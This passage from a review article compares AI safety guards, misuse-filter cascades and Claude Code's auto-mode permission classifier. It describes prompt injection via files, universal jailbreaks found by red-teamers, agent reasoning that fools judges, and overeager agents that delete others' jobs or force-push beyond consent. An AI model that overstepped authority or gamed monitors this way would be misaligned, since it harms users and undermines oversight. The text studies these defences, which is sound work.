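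One-sentence rationales were no longer enough on the new policies, where the guard trained with them scored 85.4, closer to the label-only guard than to the guard trained with full rationales. This fits the idea that reasoning helps when the guard has to apply a rule it has not learned. Sreedhar and colleagues reported only F1 for these policies, so the experiment does not show whether the advantage holds at strict thresholds.

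The result is also relevant to prompt injection, where the right decision depends on the user's task. One of the benchmarks included policies for preventing prompt injection, but rationales gave almost no benefit on that benchmark overall.

### Training on rationales without writing them

Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a guard on a mixture of examples with and without rationales, using a marker to select the mode. With reasoning off, this guard scored 84.7 on the standard benchmarks, compared with 83.2 for the guard trained only on labels. On new policies, it scored 85.5 with reasoning off, slightly above the label-only guard's 84.5 but below its own 86.8 with reasoning on. A guard may therefore learn something from rationales that it can still use when it doesn't write one.

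Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, took this further with CoLaGuard, which learns from rationales and then reasons without text. A language model normally turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token, picks one token and reads it back in. CoLaGuard skips the choice of a token and feeds a mixture of internal quantities back into itself:

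$$z_t = \lambda s_{t-1} + (1-\lambda) m_{t-1}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the next input, $s_{t-1}$ is the internal state from the previous step, and $m_{t-1}$ is an average of the model's representations of the likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The second term keeps the input close to the model's usual inputs. During training, $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0.6. A small trained component in the 8B model adjusts the mixture before the model processes it.

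CoLaGuard first learns to write full rationales from the GuardReasoner data. In the next stage, a latent step (one pass of the loop above) replaces the first step of each written rationale. Each later stage replaces one more step, up to six, which covers the whole rationale in about 80% of the examples. The last stage deletes any remaining rationale text. The latent steps have no target text, so the model learns them only through their effect on the remaining rationale and the final labels.

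Sai and colleagues then tested the finished 8B guard with some or all of its latent steps removed. The F1 scores are averages over harmful prompts and harmful replies.

| Guard | F1 | Time per message |
|---|---|---|
| CoLaGuard, no latent steps | 80.9 | 236 ms |
| CoLaGuard, 2 latent steps | 82.3 | 256 ms |
| CoLaGuard, 4 latent steps | 82.4 | 294 ms |
| CoLaGuard, 6 latent steps | 83.8 | 342 ms |
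| GuardReasoner 8B, written rationale | 83.8 | 4,408 ms |

With all six steps, CoLaGuard matched GuardReasoner's accuracy and was 12.9 times as fast. The speed-up would probably be smaller on a busy server, because a server that handles many messages at once spreads the time spent writing text across them. Liu and colleagues measured only 36 milliseconds per message for the same GuardReasoner model with software designed for high throughput.

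CoLaGuard's published lead of 8.2 points over Llama Guard 3 should be about ten, because two of Llama Guard 3's scores appear under the wrong benchmarks. The lead does not show that latent reasoning is necessary, because the two guards had different training data and Sai and colleagues did not train a label-only guard on CoLaGuard's examples. Removing CoLaGuard's latent steps does not provide the same comparison, because the model had learned to depend on them. Na's result on a smaller Llama model suggests that a well-trained label-only guard might have matched CoLaGuard too.

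*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard, which is trained using an older guard that generates an argument for a harmless reading of a prompt, then one for a harmful reading, and then a comparison of the two. LR-Guard adds 32 learned tokens to the prompt, divided among these three stages, and processes them all in one pass, without a loop. It beat the older guard in six of nine combinations of training and test data, and was 19.4 times as fast on single messages and 10.9 times as fast on batches of 50.

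If an operator wants an explanation, a separate component of LR-Guard reconstructs one from the guard's internal state, but only after the guard has produced its verdict. An attacker who distorts the explanation might therefore mislead a human reviewer but would not change the verdict.

An attacker can't read reasoning that isn't written out, but still controls the message from which the guard computes its internal states. As noted earlier, models that reason in internal states were generally easier to attack than models with a written chain of thought. Nobody seems to have checked whether this is also true of guards. Four of the ten sets of results for CoLaGuard include some adversarial prompts. CoLaGuard scored 0.3 to 3.0 points higher than GuardReasoner on three of these sets and 3.5 points lower on the fourth. All of these prompts were fixed in advance, and Sai and colleagues leave adaptive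 attackers to future work.

### The missing test with attackers

No published study appears to have run adaptive attacks on two guards that differ only in whether they write a rationale. Na calls LeanGuard robust, but only in the sense that it tolerates mistakes in its training labels. When Na corrupted 30% of the labels at random, the guard's F1 fell only from 83.0 to 80.6. This result is useful to developers whose annotators make mistakes, but the experiment did not test whether someone could get a harmful message past the guard by repeatedly rewording it. It also doesn't show that label-only guards are less affected by bad labels than reasoning guards, because Na did not train a reasoning guard on the corrupted data.

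Liu and colleagues also claim that GuardReasoner is robust to attacks, on the grounds that it improved most on benchmarks with adversarial prompts. Five of their 13 benchmarks contain such prompts, but none were written in response to GuardReasoner's verdicts.

The closest available evidence does not settle the question. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) reports that five jailbreak methods succeeded against an unguarded Llama model 55.2% of the time on average. The average fell to 7.2% with GuardReasoner, and to 6.0% and 4.8% with two label-only guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. But the largest version of the paper's own guard, which reasons about the user's intention, had the lowest rate, zero. These guards differ in their training data and base models as well as in whether they reason.

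*TraceGuard* (2026) tests guards that look for hidden manipulation in another model's reasoning. It uses an adaptive attacker, which sees the guard's verdicts and can make 20 attempts. After 20 attempts, the defence still held in 73.3% of cases for a specially trained Qwen model, compared with 20.0% for the same model without that training. The training helped against this attacker, but the paper did not include a label-only version for comparison.

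*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compares acting models rather than guards. A model that learned to reason from examples was safer than one trained with reinforcement learning to answer without reasoning when attacks added an optimised string of text to the request. The second model was safer when another language model reworded the request. A model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning did best overall. The kind of attack and the training method can evidently matter as much as whether a model reasons, so testing guards against a single type of attack would not show whether reasoning makes them safer in general.

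Label-only guards are certainly not immune. The three injection detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke wrote no rationales.

A proper test would start with Na's matched pair of Llama guards and set their thresholds to give the same false-positive rate. A separate attacker would then adapt to each guard, with the same number of attempts and access only to the verdicts. A further run would also show the attacker the rationales, to measure how much they help. The test would have to use messages that both guards catch when undisguised. At a 1% false-positive rate, Na's reasoning guard misses nine in ten harmful messages even without an attack, and counting those as successful attacks would confuse a weak classifier with one that is easy to fool.

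## Fast misuse filters that pass hard cases to a slower model

An operator can combine a quick classifier with one that reasons. In a cascade, a fast filter checks every message, and a slower model checks only the ones the filter flags. OpenAI and Anthropic both use cascades to stop people from getting dangerous help from their models, for instance with biological weapons. OpenAI's slower model reasons in text before giving a verdict, while Anthropic's only produces a score.

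### What a cascade costs and what it can catch

If the fast check costs $c_1$, the slow check costs $c_2$ and the filter flags a share $f$ of all cases, the average cost per case is

$$c_1 + f c_2.$$

Running the fast filter on every case and the slow model only on the fraction $f$ that the filter flags is cheaper than running the slow model on everything as long as $f < 1 - c_1/c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs per case of the fast and slow checks. If the slow check costs 20 times as much as the fast one, the cascade is cheaper as long as the filter flags less than 95% of cases.

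The saving can reduce recall. When the slow model can only clear cases that the filter flagged, both stages have to flag a harmful case before the system blocks it. If $r_1$ is the filter's recall and $r_{2|1}$ is the share of the harmful cases reaching the slow model that it confirms, the cascade's recall is

$$r = r_1 \, r_{2|1} \le r_1.$$

The cascade catches only misuse that both stages flag, so it can never catch more than its first stage does. Its false-positive rate is the filter's rate multiplied by the slow model's rate on the harmless cases it receives, so the filter can raise many false alarms if the slow model clears most of them.

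The invented figures below are for a million messages, 100 of which are harmful. The fast check uses one unit of compute and the slow check uses 20.

| | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked | Cost (million units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone, low threshold | 95 | 49,995 | 1 |
| Fast filter alone, high threshold | 45 | 500 | 1 |
| Slow model on every message | 94 | 1,000 | 20 |
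| Cascade, filter at low threshold | 90 | 500 | 2 |

The cascade blocks as few harmless messages as the strict filter and catches twice as many harmful ones, but it costs twice as much to run. Running the slow model on every message would catch four more harmful ones, at ten times the cost of the cascade. Those four are among the five that the filter missed, so the operator would have to lower the filter's threshold to catch them in the cascade, however good the slow model was. Flagging 10% of messages instead of 5% might raise the number of harmful messages the filter catches from 95 to 98, but it would increase the cascade's cost by half.

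Whether the slow stage pays for itself depends on what a false alarm costs. Suppose that each harmless message the system blocks costs the operator $v$ in complaints and lost business, and that the slow model clears a share $s$ of the false alarms it sees. Nearly every flagged message is harmless, so each slow check saves about $s v$, and the second stage pays when

$$s v > c_2.$$

The share of messages flagged cancels out, because more flags mean more checks but also more false alarms to prevent. In the example, $s$ is 99%, so a slow check that costs a tenth of a cent is worth running if a false alarm costs the operator much more than that. This calculation leaves out the five harmful messages that the slow model wrongly clears. The slow check prevents about 9,900 false alarms for each of them, but that may not be worth the risk if a single harmful answer could help someone build a weapon.

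### A policy that the model reads each time

In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models for classifying content, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the developer gives the model a written policy along with the text to judge. The model reasons about how the policy applies and gives its verdict. For example, a video game forum could supply a policy on posts about cheating, and a review site one on fake reviews.

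A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled according to the policy, but it isn't given the policy itself, so a change of policy requires new labels and new training. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer edits the policy text, and the model applies the new version to the next message. A model trained with deliberative alignment instead relies on the policy it learned during training.

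The open models are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding it when its verdicts matched those of human experts. The company often launches a product with a strict policy and a lot of computing power for Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policy as it learns about the real risks. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computing power.

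OpenAI published the test scores in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The first column is for a test in which the model received several policies at once and had to classify the text correctly under all of them. The other two give F1 scores on public collections of labelled messages.

| Model | Correct on every policy | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
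| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The scores in the first column understate how accurate the models are on each policy. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies. The most informative comparison is between gpt-oss-120b and the safeguard model built from it, because both reason and only the safeguard model had the extra training. That training added nearly 14 percentage points on the several-policy test but only two or three on the public sets.

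Every model in the table can reason, so the scores don't show whether reasoning makes a better classifier. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, but it gives no figures for the difference. It recommends considering such a classifier for complex risks, and using the reasoning model when a risk is new or changing, the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or developers have too few examples. This advice is consistent with the controlled tests, where rationales helped mainly with unfamiliar policies.

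The written reasoning may also misrepresent the policy. OpenAI did not train the models' chains of thought directly, and warns that they can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the supplied policy. This could mislead a developer who reads the reasoning to find out why a policy is failing.

A second concern is that the text the model has to judge comes from users and may contain instructions. OpenAI tested whether the safeguard models, used as chatbots, would obey a protected instruction when a user's message tried to override it. In one test, the 120b safeguard model succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for gpt-oss-120b, and the 20b safeguard model succeeded 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b. The safeguard models did worse on most of these tests, and OpenAI has not found out why. It considers this less important because end users are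 not supposed to talk to the models. But a moderation system still passes users' words to the model, so a test that puts instructions inside the content to be classified would be more relevant.

### Which cases reach the reasoner

Safety Reasoner is too slow and expensive to check everything. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small classifiers with high recall to find messages on the subject, and Safety Reasoner then decides whether they break the policy. Sometimes it runs while the main model is answering, so that users don't have to wait, and intervenes if it finds something unsafe.

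OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a newer version of this cascade. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, the first stage now includes activation classifiers, which look for signs of harmful content in the model's internal activity. If any first-stage classifier flags a message, it goes to the reasoner. This can only raise the first stage's recall, but it also sends more cases to the slower reasoner. For higher-risk uses, the activation classifiers can also pause an answer partway through while a separate check determines whether to block it.

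OpenAI tested the whole cascade on difficult examples, some from real traffic and some synthetic:

| Subject | Recall on prompts | Recall on answers | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

By the inequality above, the first stage must have caught at least as many cases as the whole system. It is unclear which stage missed the other fifth of the cybersecurity cases. The overall figures presumably count a case as caught if the system flagged either the prompt or the answer. If the two checks made independent mistakes, they would together catch about 95% of the cybersecurity cases:

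$$1 - (1-0.749)(1-0.798) \approx 0.95.$$

Together, the two checks caught only 80.6%, barely more than the check on answers alone, so they mostly miss the same cases. OpenAI did not publish the false-positive rate for these figures.

Attackers with enough information could still get through. The UK AI Security Institute tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards with access to the reasoner's chain of thought, the exact policy wording and the classifiers' live verdicts. In every round, often within hours, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which are single methods that work across many forbidden requests. OpenAI worked to fix the ones reported before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Real attackers wouldn't have this access. The testers also had all three kinds of information at once, so the test doesn't establish how much reading the chain of thought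 helped them.

OpenAI has continued with this layered approach. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported strengthening its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since February 2026.

### Training classifiers from a constitution

Anthropic's system learns its rules in training instead of reading a policy during use. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemistry, it permits explaining school experiments and forbids explaining how to obtain restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category, and other software translates, rewords and disguises them to add variety. The researchers also add model-written attacks and a large pool of ordinary harmless conversations. They then train one classifier to check requests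 and another to check answers as the protected model writes them.

In the first large test, an estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak. None got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype they tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude's website. A later version, trained to block only chemical weapons content, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. It stopped more than 95% of a fixed set of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The human testers never attacked this version directly, so the strongest evidence of robustness comes from the prototype, not from the version with an acceptable refusal rate.

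### Reading the model's own activations

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that an answer could look harmless when classified without the request. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This took 50% more compute, so they added a first stage that uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. With $c_2 = 1$, the compute per case is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, less than half that of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of this total, so making the second stage more efficient would save little.

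The first stage of the final design adds almost no computation because it uses a linear probe, which reads the activations Claude already produces as it answers. In the researchers' example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't raise an alarm. In training, they give the most weight to the points where its harm scores are highest, which lets the probe score the start of a harmful exchange as harmless if the exchange begins innocently.

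The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

With a first stage that uses almost no compute, the compute per case is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total at about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's 16% is not directly comparable, because it covers other products and risks.

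On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, combining the probe with the classifier worked better than either alone, because the two shared fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers did. A cascade can therefore outperform its second stage, but it can't catch an exchange that the probe never flags. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activity will be much harder for attackers to manipulate than its answers. The earlier exchanges are weak evidence for this, because the attackers were targeting other safeguards.

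### Refusals and red-teaming results

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions of the system. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
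| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system cut the refusal rate by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper's sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design, and against that figure the drop is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it, and its clearest advantage is that it costs less to run.

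The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but a single discovery is little to go on. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be

$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 12\%.$$

The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. This is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, although the target questions and rewards changed between tests. No tester found a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the final system in about 1,700 hours. Testers in the first cascade's reward programme found none either, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

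### Verdicts without written reasoning

None of Anthropic's stages reasons in text. In the 2025 system, the request classifier writes a single token and the answer classifier writes none. In the newer system, the probe and the exchange classifier contribute only scores, so an attacker has no written reasoning to manipulate.

Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers with an ordinary Claude model that they told to think step by step before classifying. The trained classifiers were more robust, but they had also learned from the constitution's examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Cost wasn't necessarily a strong argument against rationales either. The step-by-step classifiers wrote about 480 tokens per exchange but read nearly 20,000. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, the reasoning adds only about 12% to the cost. The delay is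 a bigger problem, because the model writes its tokens one after another while the user waits.

The advantage of a reasoning stage is clearest when the rules change. After Anthropic edits its constitution, it has to generate new examples and retrain its classifiers. OpenAI can edit its policy and apply it at once, and in March 2026 it published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers (OpenAI, *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). In a cascade, however, a new policy affects only the messages that the first stage passes on. OpenAI's filters select messages by subject, so a stricter rule about biology can take effect immediately because those messages already reach the reasoner. A rule about a subject that no filter covers would have no effect until OpenAI added a filter for it.

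## Claude Code's permission check, which cannot see the agent's reasoning

The permission check in Claude Code's auto mode is also a cascade. It has to decide whether the user authorised a particular action, whereas a misuse filter decides whether content is dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the mode as a preview on 24 March. Until then, Claude Code by default asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, which suggested to Anthropic that many had stopped paying attention.

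Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the agent's prose or the results of its tool calls, and it writes out its reasoning only for actions that a quick first stage has flagged. These are separate design choices, since a classifier could read everything and still answer in one word.

### Which actions the classifier judges

Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a check. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits to files outside the project, goes to the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March.

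Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager actions. An action is overeager when the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user allowed. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to cancel a job on a shared computing cluster. The agent looked up the running jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

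The exemption for project files can leave many actions unchecked. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with deliberately vague limits. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits that never reached the classifier. Auto mode missed 81.0% of all actions that went beyond the user's authority, and 70.3% of those the classifier judged. These rates are far above Anthropic's own, a difference Ji and colleagues attribute to the unusually ambiguous tasks.

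### Why the agent's words are left out

An agent about to delete something might write that the user has implicitly approved the deletion, or that the target is definitely its own. If the agent has misunderstood its task, it may write this as confidently as if it were true. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the classifier doesn't see such claims.

Claude Code withholds tool results from the classifier for a different reason, which is that injected text usually arrives in them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address for validation. The classifier never receives the file, only the agent's attempt to send the passwords, which it can block because the user didn't ask for it. An attacker can still hijack the agent, but the injected text doesn't reach the classifier, so the attacker has to make the agent propose an action that the classifier will 
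accept as authorised.

The agent's words could still reach the classifier when the agent hands part of the work to a second agent. Within that subtask, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any action it describes would look authorised. Claude Code therefore has the classifier check the instruction before the second agent starts, and review that agent's actions when it finishes.

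Anthropic tried two other inputs on its set of real overeager actions. When the classifier also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it performed worse. When it read only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic published no figures for either comparison. Because the first test added the agent's messages and the tool results together, it is unclear whether the messages, the tool results or just the longer input made the classifier worse.

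*Gaming the Judge* (2026) isolated the effect of an agent's written reasoning on AI judges by rewording the reasoning in 800 records of web agents at work and leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. The rate at which the judges accepted failed tasks as successes rose by up to 90%, and warning them not to trust the reasoning helped only partly.

Seeing the reasoning can also help a judge that is good enough to find mistakes in it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested how well models judged factual answers from Qwen3-8B, with and without its reasoning. On one set of questions, seeing the reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 84.0% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 58.2% to 33.2%. On a second set, where questions took several steps, even Claude's accuracy fell, from 84.6% to 78.4%.

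When the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, its reasoning made every judge more likely to accept wrong ones. This case is more relevant to auto mode, because the classifier is often a smaller model than the agent it checks. The experiment tested quiz answers rather than permissions, but it supports Anthropic's choice to hide the agent's reasoning from the classifier.

Withholding the agent's reasoning also prevents the classifier from using it as evidence of bad intent. If the reasoning reveals a harmful plan but each action looks innocent, only a separate monitor that reads the reasoning could notice. Auto mode can still stop an agent that hides its intentions if the action breaks a rule. Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

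### What the classifier cannot find out

If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against injections.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a similar two-stage check from the open-source agent Qwen Code and ran it with nine models. Without the tool results, the check wrongly approved 60% of forbidden job cancellations even when the user's request stated exactly which jobs the agent could cancel, because the command contained only a job number. When the researchers added the tool results, which showed whose job it was, the check approved only 4%.

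When the request did not state the limits of the user's permission, tool results did not help the classifier. Its miss rate across all task types was 58% without them and 62% with them. A tool result showing that a job belongs to a colleague is useful only if the classifier also has evidence that the user's permission excludes colleagues' jobs. None of the text in these comparisons contained an injection, so the experiment measures how much accuracy Anthropic loses by withholding text from the check, but not how much protection against injection it gains.

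Some information never appears in the conversation. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for clearing old build files. It deletes only those files in one project but also deletes the source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads. They built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed something and paired each with a "safe twin" that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

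In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with an approver that first ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and read a report of what it changed. The harm rate fell to 6.9%, and the share of safe twins blocked fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. Both approvers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the result tests the design of auto mode rather than Anthropic's classifier model.

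Without the report, letting the approver read the whole dialogue instead of only the command reduced harm from 44.1% to 17.6%, but it also increased the share of safe twins blocked from 52.0% to 61.8%. With the report, one of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm when the approver read only the command, compared with eight when it read the whole dialogue. Each test ran only once, and the dialogue may matter more in other tasks, because destroying a file is usually wrong whatever the user said. Still, the approver did not need the agent's account of a command once it could see the command's effects.

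According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier's input now also includes whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether the destination for code is public or private. Claude Code looks these facts up itself, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's claims about them.

Anthropic made some of these changes after the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test set was new to Anthropic, so the improvement was not limited to the attacks it had studied. Anthropic had also added rules about handling data, so the result doesn't show how much the extra facts contributed.

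### What the classifier's own reasoning changes

The first stage outputs a single token to block or allow the action. If it decides to block, the second stage reads the same text, reasons about it and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False positives, real traffic | False negatives, overeager actions | False negatives, synthetic leaks |
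|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Since the second stage can only clear flagged actions, the difference between the rows is its doing. It removed

$$1 - \frac{0.4}{8.5} \approx 95\%$$

of the false alarms. It also cleared some of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught:

$$\frac{17 - 6.6}{100 - 6.6} \approx 11\% \text{ of the overeager actions,} \qquad \frac{5.7 - 1.8}{100 - 1.8} \approx 4\% \text{ of the leaks.}$$

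The figures for overeager actions are imprecise because they rest on only 52 cases. The 17% is nine of those cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The second stage accounts for only about five of the missed actions. No whole number of cases out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The cases also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. The figures for leaks rest on many more cases, but Anthropic generated those attempts artificially.

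Most users would probably accept this trade. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands control back to the user. With the first stage alone, a session would reach 20 false alarms after an average of about 235 harmless actions. With both stages, it would take about 5,000.

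The two stages differ in their instructions as well as in whether they reason. Anthropic tells the first stage to "err on the side of blocking" and asks the second for careful reasoning. The cautious instruction would increase blocking by itself, and a one-word check with a neutral instruction might clear many of the actions that the second stage clears. The table shows the combined effect of reasoning and the less cautious instruction, so it doesn't establish that reasoning makes the classifier more lenient.

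A test could separate the effects of the instructions and the reasoning by running both sets of instructions with and without reasoning on every action. A simpler test would use the probability that the first stage gives to its "block" token. Anthropic could raise the threshold for blocking until the first stage also blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, then compare how many dangerous actions each version caught. Chegini and colleagues found that safety classifiers caught more harmful texts without reasoning when false alarms had to be rare, so a one-token check might do better than we would expect from its 8.5% false-positive rate. But their classifiers judged whether a text was harmful, and working out what a user authorised may take several steps.

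### Recognising the danger but misreading consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier treated the request as permission, although the user had said nothing about overwriting history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions.

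The classifier's instructions may make this mistake more likely. Under them, it checks an action against the rules for blocking, then looks for exceptions, and finally considers what the user intended. A classifier looking for a reason to allow a dangerous action will often find something that resembles approval. Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that recognised a harmful request and then reasoned their way to answering it. Hiding the agent's prose can't prevent this, because the misleading evidence is in the user's messages. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

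Yang and colleagues recorded the actions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks that Ji and colleagues had used. Of the 143 actions that exceeded the agents' authority, 132 broke a limit that the user had not stated in the request and that did not appear in the tool results. Even a classifier that reasoned well could not have inferred those limits reliably.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request that named the environment, owner and component the permission covered, and resubmitted the same actions to each product's checker.

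| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell in all three products, which is unusual because reducing one normally increases the other. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

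The Claude Code figures come from only 24 forbidden actions, and the classifier's verdicts on them varied between runs. With the original requests, it approved 13 of the 24 during the tasks, then 10 and 16 when the researchers resubmitted them. When they used the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier, approvals fell from 10 to one. But Opus 5.5 refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, switching to Opus 5.5 raised false blocks from 23 to 134.

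Codex's checker made a different mistake, treating low risk as a substitute for the user's permission. It rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the added sentences, it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but still approved 16 of them. Its explanations for 15 of the 16 mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in scale.

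Anthropic has since tightened its definition of consent. According to its documentation, a user approving an action now has to name the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action and no longer counts as standing permission. Anthropic designed the classifier never to accept consent for sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. These rules leave less to the classifier's judgment, but Anthropic's August post gives no new miss rate for real overeager actions.

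### Comparison with human approvers

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and it has since extended this to terminal and VS Code users on every plan. To justify the change, Anthropic compared auto mode with the human approval it was replacing. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. The software replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command.

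The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), and auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused only about 5% of the time, compared with about 17% early in a session. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode had allowed. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943 (89.6%), so routine human review would have added almost nothing to auto mode.

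The testers were working in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose, and might have been more careful on a real project. But users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests in practice, so inattention is not just a product of the study. The study also used clearly dangerous commands, while the classifier's typical mistakes involve ambiguous consent, so blocking 89% of those commands is compatible with the much worse results on vague tasks. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

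Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and some switch back to manual approval for risky work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer who does so whenever a session affects live systems. Such habits would make manual approval look worse than it is.

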